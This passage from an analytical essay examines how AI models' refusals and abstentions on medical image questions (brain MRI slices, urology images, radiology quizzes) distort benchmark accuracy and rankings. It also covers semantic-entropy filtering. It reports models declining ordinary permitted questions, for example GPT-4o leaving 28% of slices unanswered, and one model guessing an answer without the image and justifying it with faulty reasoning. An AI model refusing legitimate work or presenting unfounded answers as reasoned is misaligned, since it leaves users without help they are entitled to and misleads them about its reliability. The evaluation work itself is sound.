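Their doubt about effectiveness is justified, because a rule that lets through three quarters of requests gives patients little protection, particularly when repeating the question can get an answer, as it did in Aachen. With researcher accounts, evaluators could also measure what a model can do when it has to answer. That score wouldn't describe the product everyone else uses, though, so they would need to report scores for both versions.

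The researchers also suggest that Claude 3's higher accuracy and lack of refusals might indicate better-aligned training at Anthropic. This is less convincing, because Haiku gave 380 wrong answers, while GPT-4V gave 251 wrong answers if it got 467 cases right. Someone worried about patients acting on a false diagnosis could reasonably prefer GPT-4V, even though it also withheld some correct answers by declining.

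### Fewer disclaimers

Developers can also let the model answer with a warning. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) studied how often models include such a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to state explicitly that the model isn't a licensed medical professional and that its reply shouldn't replace professional advice. A suggestion to see a doctor didn't count.

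The team submitted 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images to every model three times each, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They ran all the tests between February and April 2025. The paper reports that the average disclaimer rate on images fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. On a separate set of 500 written medical questions, it fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model tested to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

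The 1.05% can't be right if it is an average over all four 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on any of the images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them on 3.1% of skin images and no others. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the four models gives about 10.4%. The same calculation gives about 20% for 2023, close to the published figure, and exactly reproduces the 2025 result for written questions. Disclaimers on images therefore fell by about half on average, almost disappearing from three companies' models but remaining common in Google's.

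A reply with a disclaimer can still give a diagnosis, but a refusal can contain a disclaimer too. A search for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" would find both kinds of reply. The study doesn't separate them, so its figures can't show whether models have become more willing to answer.

It does show that models gave more warnings on high-risk images. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rate reached 52% on mammograms in the category most suspicious for cancer. If refusals follow a similar pattern, excluding them would remove more abnormal images than normal ones and change the case mix.

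### What models have declined since

High overall scores on the quiz are some evidence that refusals have become rarer, because they limit how many cases a model can have declined. GPT-4V declined so many of its 945 cases that it couldn't have scored above 76%. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, o4-mini-high got 188 of 200 right, and the researchers attributed all 12 errors to faulty reasoning or misread input, so it apparently declined nothing. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro can have declined at most 16 and 17 cases, respectively. These limits hold even if the models had memorized some of the answers.

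The limit is looser for GPT-4o, which got 68.1% right in the study by Kurz and colleagues. Their prompt also told models to always return one of the options, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-4o would decline if it were free to. In the study covered in the next section, it gave non-answers on 28% of brain MRI slices.

A model that is more willing to answer isn't always better. Gu (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 guessed the correct answer to a medical question without the image the question was about, then justified the guess with faulty reasoning. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would give that answer full credit, even though abstaining would have been more honest.

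Refusals also depend on the product. Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study*, uploaded 16 urology images to four public chatbots in May 2025. ChatGPT-4o and Grok described all of them, Microsoft's Copilot declined four, and Gemini 1.5 declined all 16. Weeks later, Zhou and colleagues got answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro through its own web interface in at least 183 of 200 cases. The model version, the prompt and the kind of image all differed between the two studies, so it's unclear which explains Gemini's different refusal rates.

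The urology study is too small to rank the chatbots, but it shows how the way refusals are scored can change a conclusion. One researcher scored each description from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5. When the images had an arrow pointing to the main finding, the scores of ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot didn't differ significantly on the 12 images that all three described (P = 0.15). When Yudovich and colleagues gave Copilot's four refusals the lowest score, the difference became significant (P = 0.007). ChatGPT had scored 5 on all four of those images with the arrow, so they don't seem to have been especially difficult, and leaving them out removed some of ChatGPT's best results.

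Among newer models, refusal and abstention rates range from zero to more than 40%. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a recommendation for all 8,460 prompts about dental X-rays, while GPT-5.4 marked 227 of them (2.7%) as impossible to determine. The study calls these content-policy refusals but also suggests that ambiguous images caused them, which would make them abstentions. The difference matters to a dentist, who may need to retake an ambiguous X-ray but not one that a model declined because of a content rule.

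The highest refusal rate is Claude Fable 5's 41.5% on PathVQA, in tests by Okonkwo and colleagues. But the model doesn't seem to have refused medical images in general. Its refusals on six tests add up to the paper's total of 1,945, so it declined none of the 429 questions in the two radiology sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

On MedXpertQA MM, 20 of its 32 refusals were in the "Basic Science" category, which made up only 13.6% of questions overall. GPT-4V's stated reason for refusing was that it couldn't give diagnoses. That reason doesn't fit this pattern well, although many of the 32 questions were worded as patient cases.

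According to Anthropic's release documentation, when a request to Fable 5 triggers its safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in their tests through the API, where every refusal was listed under Fable 5. If the replacement works in Anthropic's own apps, a doctor using one would get an answer from Opus 4.8 to a question the researchers recorded as declined.

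## Three models on 35,711 brain MRI slices

The NEJM study didn't publish enough counts to show for certain how GPT-4V's rank depended on its refusals. A larger study of brain scans published enough to show this for the models it tested. In *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, Sozer, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave 35,711 slices from the MRI scans of 500 patients to three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a beta version of xAI's Grok. They queried all three through their APIs between November 20 and December 10, 2024, sending each slice in a separate session with no information about the patient.

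The researchers asked each model whether the slice showed any pathology and which MRI sequence it came from, meaning the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. The sequences in the dataset were T1, T1c (T1 after an injection of contrast agent), T2, and FLAIR, which resembles T2 but darkens the fluid around the brain. The researchers accepted T1 for T1c and vice versa, because a single slice doesn't always show the difference. Most of the patients had a brain tumor or another lesion, but a lesion appears in only some of a patient's slices, so only 6,997 slices (19.6%) were abnormal.

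Gemini and Grok answered every slice at the first attempt. GPT-4o left 10,006 slices (28.02%) unanswered after three attempts at each.

| Task | Gemini | Grok | GPT-4o, attempted accuracy | GPT-4o, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology present or not | 74.54% | 65.64% | 74.33% | 53.50% |
| MRI sequence | 46.38% | 66.23% | 85.98% | 61.67% |

On pathology, GPT-4o is practically level with Gemini when its non-answers are excluded, but last by 12 points when they count as wrong. On sequences, counting them as wrong moves it from first, almost 20 points ahead of Grok, to second. Grok overtakes GPT-4o on both tasks because it answered 1.39 times as often, which outweighs GPT-4o's higher accuracy on attempted answers (1.13 times Grok's on pathology and about 1.3 times on sequences).

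The paper's abstract gives both sets of figures, but its conclusion names Grok as the best at identifying sequences. Grok leads only in overall accuracy, and even then not for every sequence. With non-answers counted as wrong, GPT-4o correctly identified 59% of all FLAIR slices, compared with 22% for Gemini and 17% for Grok.

The counts behind GPT-4o's sequence accuracy are inconsistent. The text reports 22,023 correct answers, but a table lists 22,581 out of 26,263, although GPT-4o answered only 25,705 slices. The table's numerator and denominator are both 558 too high, and the error seems to come from its T1 row, which lists 6,727 correct answers, the same as the number of T1 slices GPT-4o answered. With the count from the text, attempted accuracy is 22,023/25,705, or 85.7%. The correction is small and doesn't affect the ranking.

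### What the unanswered slices could change

The next table shows seven ways to score the 10,006 unanswered slices in the pathology task. It ranks GPT-4o against the published scores of Gemini (74.5%) and Grok (65.6%) on all slices.

| Treatment of the unanswered slices | GPT-4o's accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 53.5% | Third |
| All filled in as "abnormal" | 58.4% | Third |
| Filled in by tossing a coin | 67.5% | Second |
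| Left out | 74.3% | Second |
| As accurate as on answered slices, for normal and abnormal separately | 74.8% | First |
| All filled in as "normal" | 76.6% | First |
| All right | 81.5% | First |

The first and last rows are the bounds on what GPT-4o would have scored if it had answered every slice. They are 28 points apart, and the other two models' scores fall between them. To match Gemini, GPT-4o would have needed to get 75% of its unanswered slices right. Since 82% of those slices were normal, answering "normal" every time would have been enough.

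A program that called every slice in the dataset normal would score 80.4% on pathology accuracy, higher than all three models. GPT-4o could have exceeded that only by getting more than 96% of its unanswered slices right. Pathology accuracy is therefore not a good measure of whether the models can find a lesion under any of the seven treatments.

The comparison is clearer on the sequence task. GPT-4o's bounds there are 61.7% and 89.7%, and it would have overtaken Grok by getting just over 16% of the unanswered slices right. Random guessing among the four options, with T1 and T1c interchangeable, would get about 37% of them right. That would bring GPT-4o to 72%, 6 points above Grok. So GPT-4o was almost certainly the best of the three at recognizing sequences, and it came second because it didn't always answer.

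### Three attempts

If a reply wasn't in the required format, the researchers' program sent the same request again, up to two more times. If every attempt failed, it recorded "Not answered". The category therefore mixes refusals, abstentions and possibly some badly formatted answers. GPT-4o's stated reasons for not answering ranged from ethical objections to being unable to decide, and they could change between attempts on the same slice. Sometimes it answered a slice that it had declined moments earlier.

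GPT-4o needed 71,542 requests for the 35,711 slices, or about two per slice. It gave a usable answer to 72% of the slices but to only 36% of the requests, and 42% of the requests went to slices it never answered. (Sozer and colleagues also give a figure of 1.893 requests per slice for the slices that GPT-4o did answer. This uses the mistaken count of 22,581 slices, and even that gives 1.839. With the correct count it is 1.62.)

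The study doesn't report GPT-4o's answer rate without retries, but its totals imply that the model declined between 50% and 72% of slices on the first attempt. After subtracting the first attempts and the repeats spent on slices that stayed unanswered, 15,819 repeats remain. Each slice that GPT-4o answered after first declining used one or two of these repeats, so there were between 7,910 and 15,819 such slices. Adding the 10,006 slices that it never answered gives the total it declined the first time.

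Allowing only one attempt would therefore have changed the ranking again. If GPT-4o's accuracy on the slices it answered had stayed the same, its overall accuracy on sequences would have been at most 43%, below Gemini's 46.4%. GPT-4o would then rank last on sequences with one attempt, second with three, and probably first if the program had repeated each question until GPT-4o answered.

The limit of three has no obvious justification. Lu and colleagues used the same limit for GPT-4V, while Huppertz and colleagues pressed the model until it gave a diagnosis. These rules measure different things, because resending an identical request shows how much of the refusal is chance, while pressing for an answer changes the prompt.

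The totals also suggest that non-answers weren't spread across slices purely by chance. If every slice had been equally likely to draw a non-answer on every attempt, an average of two requests per slice would imply a probability of about 62% each time, and about 24% of slices would have remained unanswered after three attempts. The actual figure was 28%, so GPT-4o seems to have declined some slices more consistently than others. More attempts would probably have reduced the number of unanswered slices, but by less each time.

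Other settings chosen by the evaluator can have the same effect. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with openly available weights on whether brain MRI slices showed a tumor or gross abnormality. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, reasons in writing before it answers. With a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), it answered only 66.8% of slices, because replies cut off by the limit counted as non-answers. With 8,192 tokens, it answered more than 99%. On the slices it answered both times, the share of abnormal slices it caught changed by less than one percentage point.

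Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) reported in an earlier audit, *Confident but Unreliable*, that six models answered between 99.6% and 100% of multiple-choice questions about brain MRI. They also tested a seventh, InternVL2.5-2B, but left it out of all the results because it gave almost no readable answers. Leaving it out was a sensible way to keep the table readable, but the near-complete answer rates therefore partly reflect which models were kept.

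The pattern was reversed in the urology test by Yudovich and colleagues, which used public chatbots instead of APIs. Gemini was the model that declined, and ChatGPT-4o answered everything. A refusal rate from either study is therefore a poor guide to how Gemini or GPT-4o behaves elsewhere.

### Which slices went unanswered

GPT-4o was somewhat more likely to answer when a slice was abnormal. It answered 74.8% of abnormal slices and 71.3% of normal ones (odds ratio 1.19). Most slices in the dataset are normal, including 82.4% of the unanswered slices and 79.6% of the answered ones. Sozer and colleagues note that the unanswered slices were mostly normal and suggest that safety systems designed to avoid missing important pathologies may be the reason, but the difference between the two groups is modest.

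Most of the gap in answer rates between abnormal and normal slices comes from a single disease. GPT-4o answered 81% of the slices showing high-grade glioma, an aggressive and often large brain tumor. It answered 72.1% of all other abnormal slices, less than a point above the rate for normal slices. GPT-4o also detected high-grade glioma better than any other pathology, at 48.9% of the slices it answered, compared with 29.8% for abnormal slices overall. The model may have answered more readily when there was something obvious to see, which is a simpler explanation than a safety system.

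This pattern didn't inflate GPT-4o's attempted accuracy. GPT-4o answered a larger share of abnormal slices than normal ones, but it was much less accurate on the abnormal slices, so the mix of slices it answered slightly lowered its attempted accuracy. Weighting normal and abnormal slices by their shares of the dataset raises the figure from 74.3% to 74.8%, as in the table above. The same happened with sequences. GPT-4o answered FLAIR slices most often (81%) and identified them least accurately (73%), and weighting the four sequences in the same way raises attempted accuracy from 85.7% to 86.3%.

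These adjustments assume that within each group, such as normal FLAIR slices, the slices GPT-4o left unanswered were no harder for it than the ones it answered. Under the selection formula, a difference in difficulty within a group would still distort the result. The study did not make GPT-4o guess on the slices it left unanswered, so its data can't reveal such a difference.

### Comparing the models without rewarding "normal"

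Calling every slice normal gives high accuracy, so a measure that gives equal weight to normal and abnormal slices is more informative. Sozer and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve shows what share of abnormal slices a test detects at each rate of false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal slice gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with a tie counting as half. Always answering "normal" gives an AUC of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

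The models gave only yes or no, so there was a single threshold. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that in this case the usual AUC is the average of sensitivity (the share of abnormal slices called abnormal) and specificity (the share of normal slices called normal). Gemini's sensitivity was 32.1% and its specificity 84.9%, so its AUC was 58.5%.

GPT-4o's non-answers can't be plotted on the curve. The researchers first ran a shared-item comparison, which dropped those slices for all three models. They then restored the slices and filled in GPT-4o's missing values in three different ways.

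| Slices scored | GPT-4o's non-answers | Gemini | Grok | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,705 answered by all | Dropped | 60.5% | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| All 35,711 | Intermediate value (0.5) | 58.5% | 56.3% | 56.2% |
| All 35,711 | Filled in as "normal" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 56.1% |
| All 35,711 | Filled in as "abnormal" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.3% |

The ranking is much more stable here than for accuracy. Gemini is significantly ahead in every row. GPT-4o and Grok are statistically indistinguishable in the first three rows, and GPT-4o falls significantly behind only if all its non-answers are counted as "abnormal".

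An intermediate value ranks an unanswered slice above one that GPT-4o called normal and below one it called abnormal. This gave GPT-4o its highest AUC on the full set, but only by a small margin. Of the slices it didn't answer, 17.6% were abnormal, compared with 17.3% of those it called normal and 34.8% of those it called abnormal, so a non-answer carried almost the same information as "normal". Treating non-answers as "abnormal" turns 8,242 normal slices into false alarms, which is why the last row is so much worse.

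*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, 2026) uses a similar rule. It reads the models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, and gives every option the same probability if no option letter is among the 20 most likely tokens. This happened for 361 answers, under 1% of the total. A failed request would have been scored as wrong, but none failed. How such answers are scored hardly matters when they are under 1% of the total, but at 28% it is enough to change GPT-4o's place.

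In the shared-item comparison, removing the slices that GPT-4o left unanswered raised Gemini's AUC by 2 points and Grok's by 1.6. Both models must therefore have done worse on those slices, with AUCs of roughly 53% and 52%, which is close to chance at telling normal from abnormal.

None of the three models is good at the task. They do so little better than a coin toss that their ranking can depend on how AUC is calculated. Muschelli warns that some software gives no credit for ties, which reduces the AUC of a yes/no test to sensitivity times specificity. Calculated that way, Grok (29.4%) would score higher than Gemini (27.2%).

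All three models are now out of date, but small open models still struggle with single slices. In tests Sabbaghziarani and colleagues published in November 2026, the average of sensitivity and specificity ranged from 51% to 66% on scans of patients treated for glioma. The strongest commercial models do well on at least one other brain MRI task. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was 91.3% accurate at judging whether a T1 and a FLAIR image were aligned, without seeing examples first.

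### From slices to whole scans

At a reviewer's request, Sozer and colleagues also grouped the slices by patient and sequence, giving 1,793 sets of about 20 slices. They counted a set as abnormal if the model had called any of its slices abnormal. GPT-4o had given an answer for at least one slice in every set, so its answer rate rose from 72% to 100%.

Non-answers still affect the results under this rule, because an unanswered slice, like one called normal, can't make the set abnormal. GPT-4o's unanswered slices gave it fewer chances to raise a false alarm, an advantage the researchers point out. It correctly classified 42.5% of the sets from patients with normal scans, compared with 31.1% for Gemini and 0.3% for Grok. But it also had fewer chances to catch a lesion, and its accuracy was the lowest of the three for every type of pathology.

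Across all sets, Grok scored 81.9%, Gemini 77.7% and GPT-4o 68.7%. But 1,480 of the 1,793 sets were abnormal, so the best constant answer is now "abnormal", which would score 82.5%. Grok came close to that score by calling almost every set abnormal.

### Unfair to GPT-4o, or too generous

Sozer and colleagues worry that counting all the unanswered slices as wrong would penalize GPT-4o unfairly, and that excluding them would introduce a severe bias in its favor. One reviewer wrote that it might not be appropriate to treat unanswered queries as incorrect, and another asked for a clearer justification of why the paper did so in some analyses but not in others.

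The first worry is justified if the aim is to measure how well GPT-4o reads MRI slices. Counting every non-answer as wrong assumes that GPT-4o would have got all 10,006 unanswered slices wrong, when random guessing would get half the pathology questions right. But 53.5% is fair for a clinic that wants a result for each slice, because it is how often GPT-4o returned a correct answer within three attempts. The figure would be lower for a clinic that asked only once.

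The second worry matters less than the researchers expected, at least for the AUC. GPT-4o was 2.7 points behind Gemini on the shared slices. If it had called all the unanswered slices normal, which takes no skill, it would have been 2.4 points behind on the full set. Dropping those slices made the task easier for all three models, so it gave GPT-4o no visible advantage over Gemini. GPT-4o would have gained an advantage if its answers on most of those slices would have been "abnormal", and the study can't rule that out.

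With unanswered slices dropped, GPT-4o's headline accuracy of 74.33% covers 25,705 slices, while Gemini's 74.54% covers all 35,711. The paper doesn't give Gemini's accuracy on the shared slices. Gemini's AUC was higher on those slices, which suggests that its accuracy there may have been a little above 74.54%. GPT-4o would then be further behind than it appears. The 74.33% figure can help someone decide whether to trust an answer GPT-4o has already given, but comparing the two models requires both scores on the same slices.

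Research on missing test results supports both worries in general. Juljugin, Stahlmann and Zapf (2026), in *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, simulated yes/no diagnostic tests with 10% to 50% of results missing. Dropping the missing results worked when they were missing purely by chance but otherwise gave biased estimates. Counting them as wrong was useful mainly as a lower bound. Filling them in repeatedly with a statistical model performed best when the gaps depended only on recorded facts, such as patient characteristics. None of the seven methods worked well when the gaps depended on the missing result itself, as they would if GPT-4o tended not to answer on slices it would otherwise have called abnormal.

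Sozer and colleagues counted GPT-4o's non-answers as wrong when they tested whether the models differed in accuracy. They told the reviewers that these tests compare the models slice by slice and require each answer to be either right or wrong. That rules out partial credit for a non-answer, but the researchers could have excluded non-answers instead of counting them as wrong. The same tests would have worked on the 25,705 slices that all three models answered, which the researchers had already used for their first ROC analysis.

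## Rejecting uncertain radiology questions to raise accuracy

Sozer and colleagues could not know how GPT-4o would have read the slices it left unanswered. When a model answers every question and a filter then withholds the answers that look unreliable, evaluators can still check whether the withheld answers were right. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) applied such a filter to 706 radiology questions. At its stricter setting, the filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3% but cut the number of right answers from 365 to 255.

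### A score, a threshold and a curve

Researchers call the general technique selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. The system scores how reliable each answer seems, shows the user the answers that meet a threshold, and withholds the rest.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The first, f, gives an answer for an input x. The second, g, determines whether the system releases that answer. In the simplest case, g(x) is 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one. Coverage is the average value of g, which is the answer rate. Risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. If every error counts as a loss of 1, risk is 1 minus attempted accuracy.

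A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the score is informative, the risk. Plotting risk against answer rate for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes as the system's entire performance profile. A filtered model's accuracy corresponds to a single point on this curve, and the evaluator can change it by choosing another threshold.

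El-Yaniv and Wiener trace the idea to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives an optimum rule that withholds an answer when the probability of the most likely one falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Chow assumed that these probabilities were known, but nobody knows them for a chest X-ray, so a practical filter needs a substitute.

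A system may have to reject many inputs to reach a very low error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener study an idealized setting in which one of the candidate rules for classifying inputs is exactly right. A system can then avoid all errors by answering only when every candidate that fits the training data agrees. With a finite number of candidates, it can answer a guaranteed share of inputs, but for linear classifiers they show a case in which it must reject every input. The radiology filter also relies on agreement, but it cannot guarantee zero errors because all of a model's answers to a question can be wrong.

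### Fifteen answers to one question

The method comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It aims to detect "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies, regardless of wording.

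In tests without images on 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy gave a randomly chosen right answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure based on exact wording. The main version uses the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A "discrete" version only counts answers, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal those probabilities.

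Wienholt and colleagues used the discrete version on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in four steps:

1. The model answers the question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes its output fairly random.
2. The same model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The program calculates the discrete semantic entropy (DSE) from the sizes of the groups.
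4. If the entropy is above the threshold, the filter rejects the question. Otherwise the model's answer is a separate one, generated at a temperature of 0.1.

With pᵢ as the share of the 15 answers in group i, the formula is

DSE = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ.

Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" ten times, "pulmonary edema" four times and "lung cancer" once. The shares are 0.667, 0.267 and 0.067, which give an entropy of about 0.35. If all 15 answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if they all differed it would be log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18. The researchers used thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, roughly half and a quarter of that maximum. The pneumonia question would be rejected only at the 0.3 threshold.

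These thresholds are more lenient than they sound. A model that gives one diagnosis nine times and a different one six times has an entropy of 0.29, so its answer passes even the strict filter. A yes/no question fails the strict filter only if the answers split eight to seven. A question with four options can never fail the lenient filter, because splitting 15 answers as evenly as possible among them gives an entropy of 0.599.

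So the score depends on how many answers a question allows as well as on how unsure the model is. This may be one reason the 0.6 threshold rejected none of the 125 questions about scan type for either model. It rejected 98 of GPT-4o's 125 answers about abnormalities, where many more answers are possible.

The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, it treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, although either would probably have satisfied the person asking. Radiology has many such pairs. When Huppertz and colleagues graded GPT-4V, they accepted "peripheral artery disease" for a narrowing of the superficial femoral artery. The narrowing implies the disease but not the reverse, so a strict check would put the two in separate groups and raise the entropy, even though a radiologist would mark both right. Refusals cause the opposite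 problem, because fifteen identical refusals would form one group with an entropy of zero, so an evaluator has to remove them first.

### From 365 right answers to 255

Of the 706 questions, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public test with 125 questions on each of four topics: scan type, imaging plane, organ and abnormality. The other 206 were the hospital cases from Aachen that Huppertz and colleagues had used to test GPT-4V. The counts in the table are recomputed from each dataset's published percentages.

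| Model and threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy (of 706) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no filter | 706 | 365 | 341 | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 | 329 | 170 | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 | 255 | 79 | 76.3% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1, no filter | 706 | 387 | 319 | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 | 378 | 248 | 60.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 | 341 | 158 | 68.3% | 48.3% |

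Two of these accuracies differ from those in the paper, which are 62.9% for GPT-4o at 0.6 and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at 0.3. The paper's figures for the two datasets add up to 329 and 341 right answers out of 499, or 65.9% and 68.3%, and its listed gains of 14.2 and 13.5 points fit these higher values. The version in *European Radiology* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) contains both errors. The 63.8% is also in the abstract, so anyone who reads only the abstract will think the filter helped GPT-4.1 less than it did.

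At the strict threshold, the filter removed 262 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 110 of its correct ones, so the model had answered 29.6% of the 372 rejected questions correctly. This is a₀, the accuracy on declined items, which the earlier studies could only estimate or bound. The selection formula gives 0.527 × (76.3 − 29.6), or 24.6 points, which is the gain that Wienholt and colleagues report.

The 47-point gap between kept and rejected questions is much wider than the estimated 12-point gap for GPT-4V's refusals on the American radiology exam. The filter therefore seems far better than those refusals at picking out questions the model gets wrong.

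Most of the benefit comes from the lenient threshold, though. Filtering at 0.6 removed 171 of GPT-4o's errors and 36 right answers, or nearly five errors for each right answer lost. Tightening the threshold to 0.3 removed 91 more errors and 74 more right answers, or about 1.2 errors for each right answer lost. Whether the stricter threshold is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

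The filter also changes which model looks better. GPT-4.1 gave more right answers than GPT-4o at every setting, yet GPT-4o has the higher attempted accuracy at both thresholds. GPT-4o's answers vary more, so the filter rejects more of them. GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.6 and GPT-4.1 at 0.3 happened to answer the same number of questions, 499. GPT-4.1 got 341 right and GPT-4o got 329, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Comparing two models at the same threshold is of little use to a buyer, and Wienholt and colleagues advise setting the threshold separately for each model.

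### How the filter made the test easier

The four types of question in VQA-Med 2019 differ widely in difficulty. GPT-4o correctly answered 81.6% of the questions about the type of scan but 13.6% of those about abnormalities. The strict filter rejected 114 of the 125 abnormality questions but only 11 of the questions about the type of scan.

| Question type (125 each) | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, kept at 0.3 | GPT-4.1, all | GPT-4.1, kept at 0.3 |
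|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 81.6% | 84.2% of 114 | 83.2% | 85.2% of 115 |
| Imaging plane | 71.2% | 79.0% of 105 | 76.0% | 77.8% of 117 |
| Organ | 69.6% | 77.3% of 75 | 80.8% | 83.6% of 110 |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 36.4% of 11 | 12.8% | 9.7% of 31 |
| All types | 59.0% | 79.0% of 305 | 63.2% | 76.1% of 373 |

How much of GPT-4o's 20-point gain comes from this change in case mix? Suppose the filter had picked questions at random within each type, keeping 114, 105, 75 and 11 of them. GPT-4o's accuracy on each type would have stayed the same on average, and its accuracy on the 305 remaining questions would have been

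(114 × 81.6% + 105 × 71.2% + 75 × 69.6% + 11 × 13.6%) / 305 = 72.6%.

So about 13.6 of the 20 points come from dropping the hardest type of question. The other 6.4 come from picking the more reliable answers within each type. The same calculation for the other settings gives:

| Model and threshold | Gain on VQA-Med 2019 | From the change in mix | From selection within types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
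| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 12.9 | 11.2 | 1.8 |

(Gains are in percentage points, and rounding makes some rows differ by 0.1.)

The gain can also be split by applying the filtered accuracies to the original mix of 125 questions per type. GPT-4o would then score 69.2%, and selection within types would account for about half the gain. But this calculation gives a quarter of the weight to the 11 abnormality questions that passed the filter, of which GPT-4o got four right. For GPT-4.1, the change in mix accounts for most of the gain either way.

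For GPT-4.1, declining every abnormality question would have raised accuracy more than the entropy filter did. That rule leaves 375 questions, of which the model got 300 (80.0%) right. The filter kept 373, with 76.1% accuracy. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, and a tool that never comments on abnormalities would be of little use in radiology. But the comparison shows that little of the improvement required information about individual images.

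If a hospital received this mix of questions, 79.0% of the answers that passed the filter would be right. But the figure misleads a user who applies it to a particular question, because that user knows what type of question it is. Someone asking GPT-4o about the organ should expect filtering to raise accuracy from 70% to 77%, a smaller gain than the overall rise from 59% to 79%.

### What is left for diagnosis

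A radiologist already knows a scan's type, its plane and the organ in view. They might need a second opinion on the 125 questions about abnormalities and the 206 hospital cases, which ask for a diagnosis. Without a filter, each model got 87 of these 331 questions right (26%). At the strict threshold, GPT-4o answered 40 and got 18 right (45%), and GPT-4.1 answered 157 and got 60 right (38%).

On the hospital cases alone, the filter kept 29 of GPT-4o's answers. Of these, 14 were right, compared with 70 right answers before filtering. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 48.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant. On CT, the filter kept answers to five of 60 cases. One of the five was right, and the filter discarded 20 other right answers.

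GPT-4.1's results on the same cases are the best evidence for the method. The strict filter removed 66 wrong diagnoses and only 14 right ones, raising accuracy from 34.5% to 45.2%, though more than half of the remaining diagnoses were still wrong. The mix of CT, MRI, X-ray and angiography cases changed slightly but became no easier, so the whole gain of nearly 11 points came from removing worse answers within each type of scan.

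The filter did not improve GPT-4.1's accuracy on the abnormality questions. The model correctly answered three of the 31 questions the filter kept (9.7%) and 13 of the 94 it rejected (13.8%). With so few correct answers, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model was more reliable when its 15 answers agreed. Its answers to the other 28 questions the filter kept were wrong but consistent enough to be released.

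### Sending the rejected questions to a radiologist

The case for the filter is strongest if someone else answers the rejected questions. With the strict threshold, a radiologist would read 372 of GPT-4o's 706 questions (53%), and these would include 77% of its errors. The same number of questions picked at random would include 53% of the errors. With GPT-4.1, the radiologist would read 29% of the questions, which would include half of the errors. Attempted accuracy matters more than overall accuracy in this arrangement, because the radiologist still answers the rejected questions.

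The model's unrejected errors still limit how accurate such a team can be. If the radiologist got all 372 rejected questions right and nobody checked the others, GPT-4o's 79 remaining errors would limit the team to 88.8%. With GPT-4.1, the 158 remaining errors would limit it to 77.6%. A radiologist who got more than 88.8% right without help would score higher by answering every question alone.

Wienholt and colleagues recommend the stricter threshold for decision support and the more lenient one where a person stays closely involved. They also say that in safety-critical work, a radiologist should verify every accepted answer before anyone acts on it. That is sensible at these error rates, but it removes most of the time saving, because the radiologist then has to look at every image. They also suggest showing the entropy next to each answer instead of withholding uncertain answers, which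 would avoid losing correct ones. They note that nobody yet knows whether filtering would make radiologists rely too heavily on the remaining answers.

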